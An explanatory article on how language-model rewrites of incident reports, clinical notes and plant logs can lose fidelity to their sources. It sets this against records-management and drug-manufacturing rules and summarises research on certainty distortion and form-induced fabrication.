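# Language Models and the Integrity of Safety-Critical Records and Incident Reports

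## What a record must preserve to count as evidence

A safety-critical record is a document or log entry that an organisation keeps as evidence of an event, an act or an observation, in work where a mistake can injure or kill someone. Examples include nursing notes, police reports, aircraft maintenance logs, the batch records of a drug factory and the reports that staff file after a near miss. People have mostly written these records by hand or typed them into forms, but since about 2023 they have also used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of the writing.

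A record has different readers over time. A nurse on the next shift checks the chart to see which drug the patient has already had. If the patient dies, an investigator uses it to work out the order of events. A court may study it years later to decide who is liable, and safety researchers read it alongside thousands of others to find patterns that no single ward would notice. The writer usually has only the next shift in mind, but details that seem unimportant at the time, such as a clock time, a "maybe" or the name of whoever silenced an alarm, can determine what an investigator concludes.

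By the time someone reads a record as evidence, there is often nothing else to consult, so they usually can't recover what it left out. The patient may have died, the nurse may have worked two hundred shifts since, a technician has probably reset the machine, and the ward's system has recorded over the video. Memory is a poor substitute, and a witness who rereads the record before giving evidence may end up remembering the text rather than the event.

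### Source, record and rewrite

The *source* is the earliest capture of the event from which a later text derives, such as an audio recording, a video, a raw machine log or a first-hand note. The *record* is what the organisation keeps as evidence, and it may be the source itself, as with a handwritten logbook. A *rewrite* is any text that a language model produces from a source or an earlier record, whether the user wanted a draft, a summary, a correction or a translation. *Fidelity* is agreement between a record's content and what its source supports. A record has *integrity* if nobody has altered it without authority or without trace since it was stored.

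Suppose something goes wrong with an infusion pump on a hospital ward at night. At 03:10 the nurse dictates into a phone that the pump alarmed about ten to three, that she thinks she silenced it once, maybe twice, and that when she looked it was on 12, not 2. A language model turns this into an incident report. In the report, the pump alarmed at 02:50, the nurse silenced the alarm, and the rate was 12 millilitres an hour instead of the prescribed 2. She reads the report at the end of her shift, notices nothing odd and signs it. The hospital stores it with an audit trail, a time-stamped history of who created, viewed or changed it. Thirty days later the system deletes the dictation.

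A year later, nobody has altered the report, so its integrity is intact, and any check that the hospital runs on the stored file, including the cryptographic checks that some logging systems offer, will confirm this. But the report lacks fidelity to what the nurse dictated. It changes "about ten to three" to 02:50, a time that an investigator may now match to the minute against the pump's own log. It omits the possible second silencing and adds a prescription, which the nurse never mentioned. By "not 2" she may have meant the rate at which she had left the pump an hour earlier, in which case the question is who or what changed it, rather than why someone ignored an order. The report leaves no room for that reading, and an investigator cannot recover it without the dictation.

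The word "integrity" tends to hide this gap. Medicines regulators speak of "data integrity", which in the glossary to the draft revision of PIC/S's *Chapter 4* covers the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data, and so includes fidelity. (National medicines inspectorates align their rules through PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme.) Computer security engineers use "integrity" more narrowly to mean that the data have not changed. A company can therefore buy a system that guarantees integrity in the engineers' sense and believe that it has met the regulators' requirement.

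ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, lists four separate characteristics of an authoritative record. An authentic record is what it purports to be, and comes from the person and time it purports to come from. A reliable record is one whose content readers can trust as a full and accurate representation of the facts. A record with integrity is complete and unaltered, and a usable record is one that people can find, retrieve and interpret. Reliability in this sense is close to fidelity. To be reliable under the standard, a record should also be created at the time of the event or soon afterwards, either by someone with direct knowledge of the facts or by a system that the organisation routinely uses to carry out the business in question.

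A model that drafts the pump report fits neither description well. It has no direct knowledge of the ward. It may be in routine use, but the obvious examples of a record-making system, such as a cash till or a booking system, carry out the transactions they record. The pump's own log would qualify. Like a secretary who was not in the room, the model has only the nurse's words to work from.

### Where a language model enters

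Models now enter this chain at several points, and what survives of the source differs from one to the next.

Transcription comes first. Software turns speech into text, and its mistakes carry into every later step. Drafting tools go further and produce a first draft, the text before any person edits it. AI scribes draft clinical notes from consultations, and similar products draft police reports from body-worn camera audio. Models also summarise long charts or a week of machine logs. In this case, at least, the longer text normally stays on file for anyone who doubts the summary.

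Correcting grammar may be among the riskier uses, though it looks like the most harmless. When a nurse or an engineer types a first-hand note and clicks a button to tidy it, the tidied version can replace the original in the same box before anyone has saved it, and the source is lost. Translation leaves the source intact, but in a language that a later reader may not know. Form-filling can lose the writer's uncertainty, because the model must turn free text into a severity grade, a cause code or a tick box, and a drop-down menu generally has no option for "maybe".

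An account from drug manufacturing illustrates the last of these. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a client whose AI tool classified deviations (departures from approved procedure). The tool processed the incident description, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk level and content for the corrective plan. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company later compared sites, it found that one site's deviations had all been rated low or medium risk. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool found no words like "sterile" in a description, it rated the event low, or medium at most. Some of those events deserved a high rating. As in the pump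 case, the entries were properly approved and stored but misstated what had happened. This is one consultant's anecdote, and it gives no counts.

Models also write the documents that people later use to judge an event. Scilife, a vendor of quality-management software, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) devoted a separate part of an April 2026 warning letter to a drug maker's inappropriate use of AI. AI agents had written the company's specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, and its quality unit had not checked them properly. The case involved much wider failures of manufacturing practice. Still, if a master record is wrong, an accurate record of a batch that followed it may show no deviation.

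### Changing a record without hiding the earlier entry

Documentation rules in medicine and drug manufacturing have long allowed people to correct a record, provided the earlier entry remains visible.

Clinicians correct an error in a paper record by drawing a single line through it, so that the words stay readable, and adding their initials and the date. If they remember something later, they write a *late entry*, labelled as such, with the date and time of writing and the time of the event. An *addendum* adds new information to a finished note without changing the existing text. When contractors for Medicare, the US public insurer, review medical records, they likewise require an amendment to have a label, a date and an author, and the original content to remain.

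The timing of a change is itself evidence. A note that a doctor amends within the hour reads differently from one amended the day after a complaint arrives, and a reader can tell the two apart only if the record preserves both versions and their dates.

In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 governs electronic records that companies keep under FDA requirements. Section 11.10(e) requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record the date and time of every operator entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes an electronic record. Changes to a record "shall not obscure previously recorded information," and companies must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it belongs to.

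European drug makers work under the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under the European Commission's *Chapter 4* (2011), on documentation, anyone who alters an entry should sign and date the change, keep the original information readable and, where appropriate, give the reason. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), on computerised systems, is less strict than the American rule about audit trails, since companies need only consider one on the basis of a risk assessment. It is stricter about reasons, since anyone who changes or deletes relevant data should document why.

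The pump report would largely satisfy these rules, even though it had lost the words "about" and "maybe twice". The rules all protect information that someone has already recorded, and those words were lost before the hospital's system stored any text. The audit trail could not show this loss, because there was no earlier entry to change. A hospital could therefore follow the amendment rules exactly and keep an unbroken history of a report that was wrong when it was first stored.

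The draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, which European regulators put out for comment in July 2025, would tighten the audit trail considerably. Systems would log who made a change, the old and new values, and the time. They would also prompt the user for a reason and prevent users from editing the trail. A record changed after signature would have to appear as unsigned, which would expose a model's later tidying of a signed note. But the duty to log covers "all manual user interactions", and a model's rewrite inside an open editing window does not clearly count as one, although the click that accepts the text does. Such a trail would show that the nurse accepted a report at 07:00, but not the dictation that came before.

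One clause in the European rules does concern meaning. Since 2011, the European Commission has expected companies that transfer data to another format or system to check, as part of validation, that the data "are not altered in value and/or meaning". The clause was written with database migrations in mind, but read literally it also describes the check a rewrite should undergo, since turning speech into a report is a transfer to another format. A computer can easily check values by comparing two numbers, but checking meaning requires a person or a system to compare two texts, and few systems do so routinely. The corresponding clauses in the draft revision require validated interfaces and a validated process, and do not mention meaning.

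### The ALCOA+ criteria

Medicines inspectors judge records by a checklist called ALCOA+. The letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the plus sign adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The draft revision of Chapter 4 adds a tenth criterion, traceable, and a second plus sign. The checklist applies to drug makers and not to police stations or most hospital wards, but none of its criteria is specific to drugs. The definitions below come from the table in the draft chapter, which has the fullest definitions the regulators have published.

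*Attributable* means that a reader can identify which person or computerised system performed a recorded task, and when, and can do the same for every later change. Before language models, a nurse's signature normally identified both who made an observation and who wrote it down. When a model rewrites the report, the observer and the writer are no longer the same. In the pump report, the nurse made the observation, the model produced the wording, and the nurse accepted it. The model added the word "prescribed". The nurse is accountable for that word because she signed the report, but she will not be able to tell an investigator where it came from.

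The PIC/S draft provides part of a remedy. It calls for each signature to have a clear meaning, whether review, approval, responsibility or authorship, so a nurse could honestly sign as reviewer of a text she did not write. It also makes the company that uses AI accountable for anything the AI produces or processes. This settles who is responsible for an error but does little for attribution, because it does not show who observed what a sentence describes. For that, a system would have to keep the tool's name and version, its input, and a note of which passages a person later changed. A smaller problem is that the draft calls for the individual who made an alteration to sign it, and there is no such individual when a model made the alteration.

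*Contemporaneous* means that people record actions, events and decisions as they happen, and that the record shows what influenced a decision at the time. A model can help here, since a scribe that produces a note within minutes of a consultation may well meet this standard better than a doctor who writes up twelve patients from memory in the evening. But a single timestamp can mislead. The pump report has at least three relevant times: the alarm, the dictation at 03:10 and the signature at 07:00. A system that shows only the signature time makes the text look later than the observation, while one that backdates the report to the dictation makes it look more immediate than it is.

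Hindsight is harder to spot. Many tools give the model other parts of the chart along with the dictation, so that it can fill gaps. Suppose the patient's blood pressure collapsed at 05:00 and the model had that reading when it drafted the report. A phrase such as "the patient showed early signs of deterioration" could then appear in the account of 02:50, although no one on the ward thought so at the time. The label and second date on a late entry warn the reader that it may include later knowledge, but a rewrite mixes early and late knowledge without marking which is which.

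*Original* means the first capture of the information. If that capture was dynamic, as with an instrument file that a user can search and query, it should remain available in that state. A rewrite is never original. Regulators call it derived data, and the draft chapter calls for enough traceability to reconstruct all the processing between the original and the rewrite. Under the definition of data integrity, a true copy can take the place of an original, but even a good summary is not a copy.

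The rule seems to require companies to keep the dictation, but there are two ways around it. First, the European Commission's 2011 chapter lets companies define which electronic data count as raw data, provided that they include at least all data on which they base quality decisions. If managers base their decisions on the finished report, a company might argue that the report is the raw data and the audio only a means of producing it. The draft glossary makes that argument harder by defining raw data as an original record, the "first capture of stored information". But the word "stored" creates the second loophole. Some products process speech as it arrives and keep no audio, so the first stored information is the model's own text, and a rewrite becomes the original by default. Inspectors probably did not intend this, and the draft's main table refers to the first capture of information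 without the word "stored", but a vendor's lawyer would still cite the glossary.

*Accurate* means that the record truthfully represents the facts, whereas fidelity means that it matches its source. Suppose the nurse reported a rate of 12, but the pump's log shows 10.2. A model with access to the log might change the number in the nurse's report to 10.2. The number would then be correct, but the report would be unfaithful, and an investigator would lose the most useful fact in it, which is that a trained nurse looked at the display and read 12. Witnesses' mistakes are evidence about lighting, fatigue and bad screens. An accurate account of the event should therefore include the log alongside the nurse's unaltered statement.

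*Complete* means that the record contains all information critical to recreating the event, including metadata, the data that give a record its context. The draft allows the level of detail to vary with how critical the information is. This is sensible for human writers but risky for summaries, because shortening a text means guessing what later readers will need, and nobody on the night shift knows yet what will turn out to be critical. When a person makes that guess, an investigator can at least ask them about it afterwards.

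The other criteria mostly concern how people handle a text after it is written. A rewritten record may meet some of them better than one written by a tired person.

| Criterion | What it requires | What a rewrite does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Readers can read the text and take it in only one way | Usually improves it, but may remove an ambiguity that was really in the source |
| Consistent | Dates, units, rounding and sequence follow one scheme | Makes formats uniform; may also put events into a tidy order that the witness never gave |
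| Enduring | The record stays intact for the whole retention period | Leaves the stored report as durable as before, while the source behind it may expire |
| Available | Reviewers can get at the record in readable form | Makes searching easier than with audio, which also makes the audio look dispensable |
| Traceable | Readers can follow the record's history and modifications | Breaks the trace unless the system keeps the source, the first draft and each later version |

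An audit by checklist can miss this problem. A reviewer who opens the pump report will find a signed document that is legible, consistent, durable and available. The report falls short on other criteria, which the reviewer cannot judge from the document alone.

### Europe's unfinished rules on AI

The EU texts in force date from 2011 and do not mention language models. From July to October 2025, the European Commission consulted on revisions of Chapter 4 and Annex 11 and on a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S wrote all three, and the Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* presents them as a single framework for information technology in drug manufacturing.

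PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies only to models that no longer learn during use and that always return the same output for the same input. Under the annex, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They may use them in less critical work if a qualified and trained person is always responsible for making sure that the output suits its purpose. The regulators' concept of data integrity includes accuracy and completeness, so on a natural reading the annex would rule out using a language model to draft a batch record or a deviation report.

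Industry objected. EMA's *Summary notes* (2026) of a February meeting list a request for more flexibility, so that language models could be used even in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that many respondents thought the guidance should not prohibit any technology outright, but should consider the intended use, the controls and the oversight. In response, EMA arranged a two-day workshop. According to its announcement, *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*, outside experts would speak on 30 June 2026 and the drafting group would review their comments on 1 July.

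Supporters and critics of the ban both have a case. Validation in this industry means showing by test that a system does the same thing every time, which is hard to show for a model that words the same dictation differently on Monday and on Tuesday. Critics can answer that repeatability doesn't guarantee fidelity, since a deterministic model could turn "about ten to three" into an exact 02:50 on every run and still pass a repeatability test. For records, it matters more whether anyone compares the output with the source, and neither a ban on one class of technology nor a general appeal to human oversight settles that. The draft seems to address this problem. Under its provisions, a company that tests a model less because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's performance like any other manual process and keep records of the reviews, which may mean checking every output.

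The timetable has slipped. In February, EMA expected to have a final Annex 22 by the end of 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online, which still described the text as a consultation draft on 4 November. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the publication date. Paris reported that reviewers had finished with the comments on Chapter 4 by April but still had around 2,900 comments on Annex 11 to review in detail. As of December 2026, a European drug maker that lets a language model draft its records must therefore still follow the 2011 texts. Hospitals, airlines and police forces are covered only by the record-keeping rules of their own fields. Nearly all of those rules took shape when the person who signed a record had also written it, though some US states now have laws on AI-drafted police reports.

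## How a single rewrite changes what a record says

In the pump report, the model made a rough time exact, dropped a detail and added a prescription. Each change would mislead an investigator differently. A single rewrite by a model can change a record in at least seven ways.

An *omission* leaves out a fact from the source that matters to a later reader. A *fabrication*, which many studies call a hallucination, is a statement the source does not support. A *wrong value* is a number, unit or direction that differs from the source. *Certainty distortion* occurs when a rewrite meant to preserve meaning sounds more or less sure than its source. *Lost attribution* removes the mention of who said or saw something, so that hearsay reads like established fact. A rewrite can also change the *order of events*, or assert a *cause* where the source gave only a sequence.

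### A log entry and its rewrite

The following example is fictional, and it packs more errors into one paragraph than a current model would probably make at once. A control-room operator at a chemical plant types this entry near the end of a night shift:

> 04:12 high-level alarm on tank 4, acknowledged. Panel read 91%. Reyes radioed from the tank that the sight glass looked nearer 70. Level transmitter may be drifting again, not sure. Cut feed valve to 20% open a minute or two later. Relief valve lifted about 04:19. Reyes says he smelled solvent by the pump before that; I didn't go out. Saw transfer pump stopped at 04:25, don't know when it tripped. Another alarm came up somewhere in there, didn't catch which. Told shift lead.

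The operator clicks a button to tidy the text and gets the version below. Italics mark the words that changed the content.

> At 04:12 the high-level alarm on tank 4 sounded and the operator acknowledged it. The level transmitter *was drifting*: the panel showed *approximately* 91% against *70% on the sight glass*. The operator *promptly* reduced the feed valve *by* 20%, *in line with procedure*. The transfer pump *then tripped, causing* the relief valve to lift *at 04:19*. *After the release, a solvent odour was noted* near the pump. The operator informed the shift lead.

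| Change | Log entry | Rewrite | Question it would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Another alarm came up, not identified | No second alarm | Was there a second fault, and did anyone respond to it? |
| Fabrication | No mention of a procedure | "in line with procedure" | Did the operator follow the procedure, and was there one? |
| Wrong value | Valve cut *to* 20% open | Valve reduced *by* 20% | How much liquid was still entering the tank? |
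| Raised certainty | Transmitter "may be drifting again, not sure" | Transmitter "was drifting" | Was the tank really too full? |
| Lowered certainty | Panel read 91% | "approximately 91%" | Had the reading passed the point where the feed should shut off by itself? |
| Lost attribution | Reyes smelled solvent; the writer stayed inside | "a solvent odour was noted" | Whom should investigators interview, and who breathed the vapour? |
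| Changed order | Smell came before the valve lifted | Smell came after the release | Was the pump already leaking? |
| Asserted cause | Pump found stopped at 04:25, time of trip unknown | Pump trip made the valve lift | Why did the relief valve open? |

The remaining changes are smaller. The record now gives the valve's lift time as exactly 04:19, and Reyes's rough look at the sight glass has become an unattributed reading of 70%. The rewrite replaces an interval with "promptly", which is praise and doesn't give the time taken. It also drops the word "again", which would have led an investigator to check the maintenance records for who already knew about the transmitter.

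On its own, the rewrite describes a bad sensor, a pump failure and an operator who followed the rules. The log entry fits that account, but it also fits one in which the tank really was overfilling and the pump had been leaking solvent for some minutes. The operator's admissions in the log, such as "didn't catch which", also give an investigator reason to check other evidence, in this case the alarm system's history, while the rewrite has no visible gaps to prompt that check.

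Fabrications are easier to find than omissions. Anyone who still has the source can catch a fabrication by checking each statement in the rewrite against it. To catch an omission, they have to go through the source and decide which of the missing facts matter.

### What existing error categories cover

Researchers who study automatic summaries have sorted errors in similar ways. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) defined seven categories and had annotators apply them to 2,250 machine summaries of news articles, sentence by sentence. Their "circumstance error" covers a wrong time, place, manner or modality (whether something is so, may be so or must be so), so it includes many distortions of certainty. Their "discourse link error" covers wrong order and false causal links, and their "out of article error" is a fabrication.

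This scheme has no category for omission. The annotators judged the sentences of each summary, so they had no sentence to mark when a fact was missing. If a buyer scores drafting tools only on unsupported statements, a tool can therefore improve its score by writing less. A later taxonomy, *HAD* (2025), includes omission and defines it as leaving out necessary information, but someone still has to decide what information is necessary in a safety record.

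*NTS-CoT* (2026) reports that both kinds of error were common in model summaries for news timelines, which resemble incident chronologies. Volunteers who checked the summaries found unfaithful content in 28.6% of those covering single articles, from a sample of 1,500 articles. They found missing information in 23.7% of 300 summaries of the events of a particular date. A terse log entry may well be harder to summarise than a news article, because journalists write for strangers and include names and dates. Figures for clinical notes come from separate studies of AI scribes.

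Automatic checkers can mistake a correct value for an error when it is written in different units. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a checker that was right on 96.7% of correct statements. When the researchers rewrote the same quantities in other units, such as 95 °C as 368.15 K, its accuracy fell to 36.5%. Training on such pairs raised it to 98.2%. An organisation that relies on automatic checks would need to know whether its checker has had that training, because users soon learn to ignore a checker that flags correct conversions.

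Linguists study attribution as *evidentiality*, the way a language marks how a speaker came to know something. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) distinguishes between witnessed, inferred and reported information. In the log entry, the operator witnessed the panel reading, inferred that the transmitter might be drifting, and reported the smell on Reyes's word. The rewrite no longer distinguishes between them.

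Models also seem to handle these distinctions less consistently than people do. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews an earlier test with Turkish suffixes, in which a source's credibility affected people consistently but affected models inconsistently and often in the wrong direction. That test concerns how models interpret an attribution, and a model might still copy "Reyes says" faithfully into a rewrite. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) is closer to record-keeping because it examines whether a speaker's expressed certainty survives when an AI system compresses what people told it into stored memory.

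### How often a rewrite changes certainty

Researchers can measure certainty distortion by comparing the wording of two texts, without knowing whether the claim is true. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for scientific and medical sentences.

The definition of certainty distortion starts from an imagined score *c*, between 0 and 1, for how certain a text sounds. For a source and its rewrite, the difference *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source) is zero if the rewrite preserves the certainty of the source, positive if it sounds surer and negative if it sounds less sure. A model's rate of certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which the difference is not zero. A rate of 40% means that four in ten rewrites sound either more certain or less certain than their source. The rate does not measure the size of the shifts, so a slight change of tone counts as much as a "may"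 that becomes an "is".

The team used another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, as a judge because such a score cannot be read directly from a text. They gave it each pair without identifying the original. The model reasoned about the wording, then rated the pair on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It rated every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two ratings favored different texts, the team counted the pair as a tie.

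Five models rewrote 397 sentences stating scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, following short, plain instructions like those an ordinary user might write. They either paraphrased the science sentences or rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist would, and either paraphrased the radiology sentences or simplified them for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty shifted.

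| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. However, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were roughly balanced on the science sentences, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on the radiology sentences. Where models raised certainty more often, this could be partly because a hedged sentence has more room to become more certain than a flat statement does. The team therefore compared equally large groups of the least and most certain sentences. In radiology, models made 25% to 30% of the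 uncertain sentences more certain, but weakened fewer than 16% of the certain ones.

A model can change a finding by altering only a few words. A radiologist wrote that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", and a model paraphrased this as "a normal size". In another report, a patch in the right lung was "concerning for pneumonia", which a model changed to "a strong likelihood of pneumonia". Both rewrites read well and keep the topic and the body part, so a hurried reader would probably accept them.

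Larger models were not reliably better. On news rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the nano version. On radiology paraphrases, the Claude models were all between 27% and 29%. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate there, at 11.1%, but it was also the judge. The team checked the ranking of the GPT models with an older, separately trained classifier and got the same order. These rates may not apply to the models released since.

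The figures depend on the judge's accuracy, for which the evidence is decent but narrow. When 129 people gave verdicts on 240 pairs, they agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which is usual for judgements of certainty. The judge's verdicts correlated with the group's average at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. In an earlier test, a version of the judge caught 99 of 100 deliberate reductions in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. It also found a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that the team had built to be equally certain, so some of the measured distortion is probably noise. The people saw only scientific sentences. Nobody has compared the judge's sentence-level verdicts with a panel of readers for radiology, which is closer to a safety record.

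The radiology sentences were also not a typical sample, because the team picked half of them for their uncertain wording. When models rewrote the whole findings sections of 800 reports, only 2% to 5% of the sentences shifted, since most sentences there state plain observations. That rate is more realistic for ordinary reports, though the method for matching sentences across whole documents has been checked less. Even so, at 5%, two ten-sentence reports would contain one shifted sentence on average. Shifts in hedged sentences matter most, because the hedge often concerns the diagnosis.

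People distort certainty too. When Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to news sentences that journalists had written about the same findings, it flagged a shift in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. They caution that this was not a controlled comparison, as the journalists may have had other information and other aims. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared models and people on a related fault, conclusions that generalise beyond what a study found. Across 100 medical articles, the odds of such a conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, which are all old now. Neither study compared models with tired operators writing from memory, which would be more relevant to judging a drafting tool.

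Instructing a model to be careful can reduce distortion but does not eliminate it. Belem and colleagues added three instructions in turn, on the science sentences only: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewriting. The instruction about certainty removed most of the upward bias, leaving increases and decreases roughly balanced. This helps a researcher averaging over thousands of texts more than an investigator reading one report, because about four in ten rewrites still differed from their source in one direction or the other.

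### When the user asks only for grammar

In all of these tests, the models were told to reword, but staff who tidy a record may want only the grammar corrected. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) included grammar-only correction among five kinds of editing.

The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on each one, so the researchers could compare these revisions with edits of the same first drafts by GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. To measure changes in meaning, they converted each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions, while the models' edits moved them further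 and mostly in the same direction. The paper reports a worrying amount of movement even for grammar edits.

In one example, a student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude's grammar edit reversed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", made the second more certain by removing "perhaps", and added a condition about production costs. The argument's premise now supports the opposite conclusion. The same error in a maintenance log could make a reason for grounding an aircraft read as a reason to fly it.

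The design makes the general result harder to apply to records than the example suggests. In the main runs, the models also received the expert's comments, which dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. Some of the changes made under the instruction "Revise this essay for grammar" may therefore have been responses to those comments. In runs without the comments, reported in an appendix, the shift for grammar edits was about a third as large by one measure (0.012 instead of 0.033 for Gemini, and 0.013 instead of 0.042 for GPT-5 mini). The paper's "minimal edits" category is even less informative, because the instruction was to rewrite the essay at a similar length.

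Asking a model only to correct grammar therefore seems much safer than asking it to improve a text, but a small average shift in the embeddings does not show that the facts stayed the same. An embedding summarises a whole essay, and it would probably move very little if one "perhaps" disappeared or one "to" became a "by". Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed the writer's conclusion, and they support this with examples rather than a count. For a log entry, the useful figure would be the share of grammar edits that change at least one fact, which embeddings cannot measure.

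The same study also found that models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% when told to rewrite at similar length. Students who revised their own essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Removing "I" from an opinion essay mainly weakens the writer's voice, but in a witness's note "I" matters for attribution because it separates what the writer saw from what the writer heard, as in the operator's "I didn't go out".

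### Why models make these changes

The usual explanation is that training pushes models to write fluent, complete and conventional text, but a good first-hand note is often none of these. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation.

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on people's judgements of which answers are better. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models vary their wording less after this stage, and that the people judging the answers favour familiar text. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that a preference for confident phrases appeared after training on human feedback, and that the people giving the feedback penalised expressions of doubt. Readers relied on an answer introduced with "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, but on one introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's"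 only 4% of the time.

These experiments concerned answers to questions, and Belem and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the same training causes certainty distortion in rewriting. None of their experiments isolates its effect, but their results weaken some other explanations. Models normally pick each word partly at random, but when the team made them always choose the most probable next word, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty. Shorter output did not fully explain the shifts. The models' own views did not explain them either, since whether a model agreed with a scientific claim had almost no relation to the direction in which it changed the certainty. It remains plausible that models have absorbed the habits of each genre. In news style, for instance, Claude and Gemini tended to use stronger verbs such as "discovered".

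The evidence on order and cause is older and less direct. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 could always put two historical events in order, but got a list of five entirely right only about half the time. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024), Llama 2 models were trained on statements about which event came first. When asked which event caused which, they inferred causes from the order alone. Larger models did so more often, although further training corrected the error. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) found that GPT-4o tended to infer what caused what from the order in which a story mentioned events.

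None of these experiments asked a model to rewrite a record, and current models are far more capable than those tested. Plausibly, a model's tendency towards smooth prose leads it to join two separate observations with "causing", because a connected paragraph reads better than a list. A record instead needs what *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls causal caution, which means declining to infer a cause and stating what evidence is missing.

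Forms are the best-tested cause, at least for fabrication. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models questions whose answers were not in the input, and changed only the format of the reply. In one set, the models had to describe how people had reacted to a social media post, but they saw only the post and the number of replies, not the replies themselves. When GPT-5.5 could reply in prose, it invented a reaction in 2% of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required sentiment field, it invented one every time. Ten of the thirteen models reached 100% on the required form, but many of those ten also invented reactions in most of their prose answers, so the GPT-5.5 result is the clearest evidence that the form itself was responsible.

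The type of field mattered too. In a second set, the input was a customer-support ticket for a call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer from the menu in all 20 trials, but it never made up a quotation, because the text field allowed it to write that none was available. Incident forms have many menus, for severity, cause and contributing factors. If the same behaviour carries over, readers should trust those fields less than the free text beside them, though safety teams count the menu fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in the required form for the social media posts in 90% of trials but refused for every ticket. Since behaviour varied with the subject, it isn't safe to assume that either result would hold for a form about a ruptured pipe.

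Telling the model not to guess helped little. In a small test of ten trials per model, a ban on inferring sentiment made no difference to four of the six models when they had to fill in the field. Adding an "insufficient evidence" option worked better. GPT-5.5 used it every time, and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always. But all nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials. The versions tested were small ones that a hospital or plant might run on its own computers to keep its records confidential.

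## How errors build up when records are edited repeatedly

A record seldom stops at one rewrite. A doctor's admission note feeds a handover sheet, the handover sheet feeds a referral letter, and at the end of the year someone condenses the letter into a summary. If a language model produces each document from the one before it, nobody in the chain goes back to the source. A fictional example:

| Document | Made from | What it says |
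|---|---|---|
| Admission note | The patient's own words | Thinks penicillin gave her a rash as a child; her mother told her, not sure which drug |
| Handover sheet | Admission note | Reports a childhood rash with penicillin |
| Referral letter | Handover sheet | Penicillin allergy (rash) |
| Yearly summary | Referral letter | Known penicillin allergy |

Each line shortens the one above it tolerably, and a reviewer who compared two neighbouring documents would probably accept the change. But by the last line, a half-remembered family story has become a known allergy, and a doctor may now withhold the best antibiotic. An investigator who finds the allergy in three documents may also treat them as independent evidence, although they all derive from one uncertain sentence.

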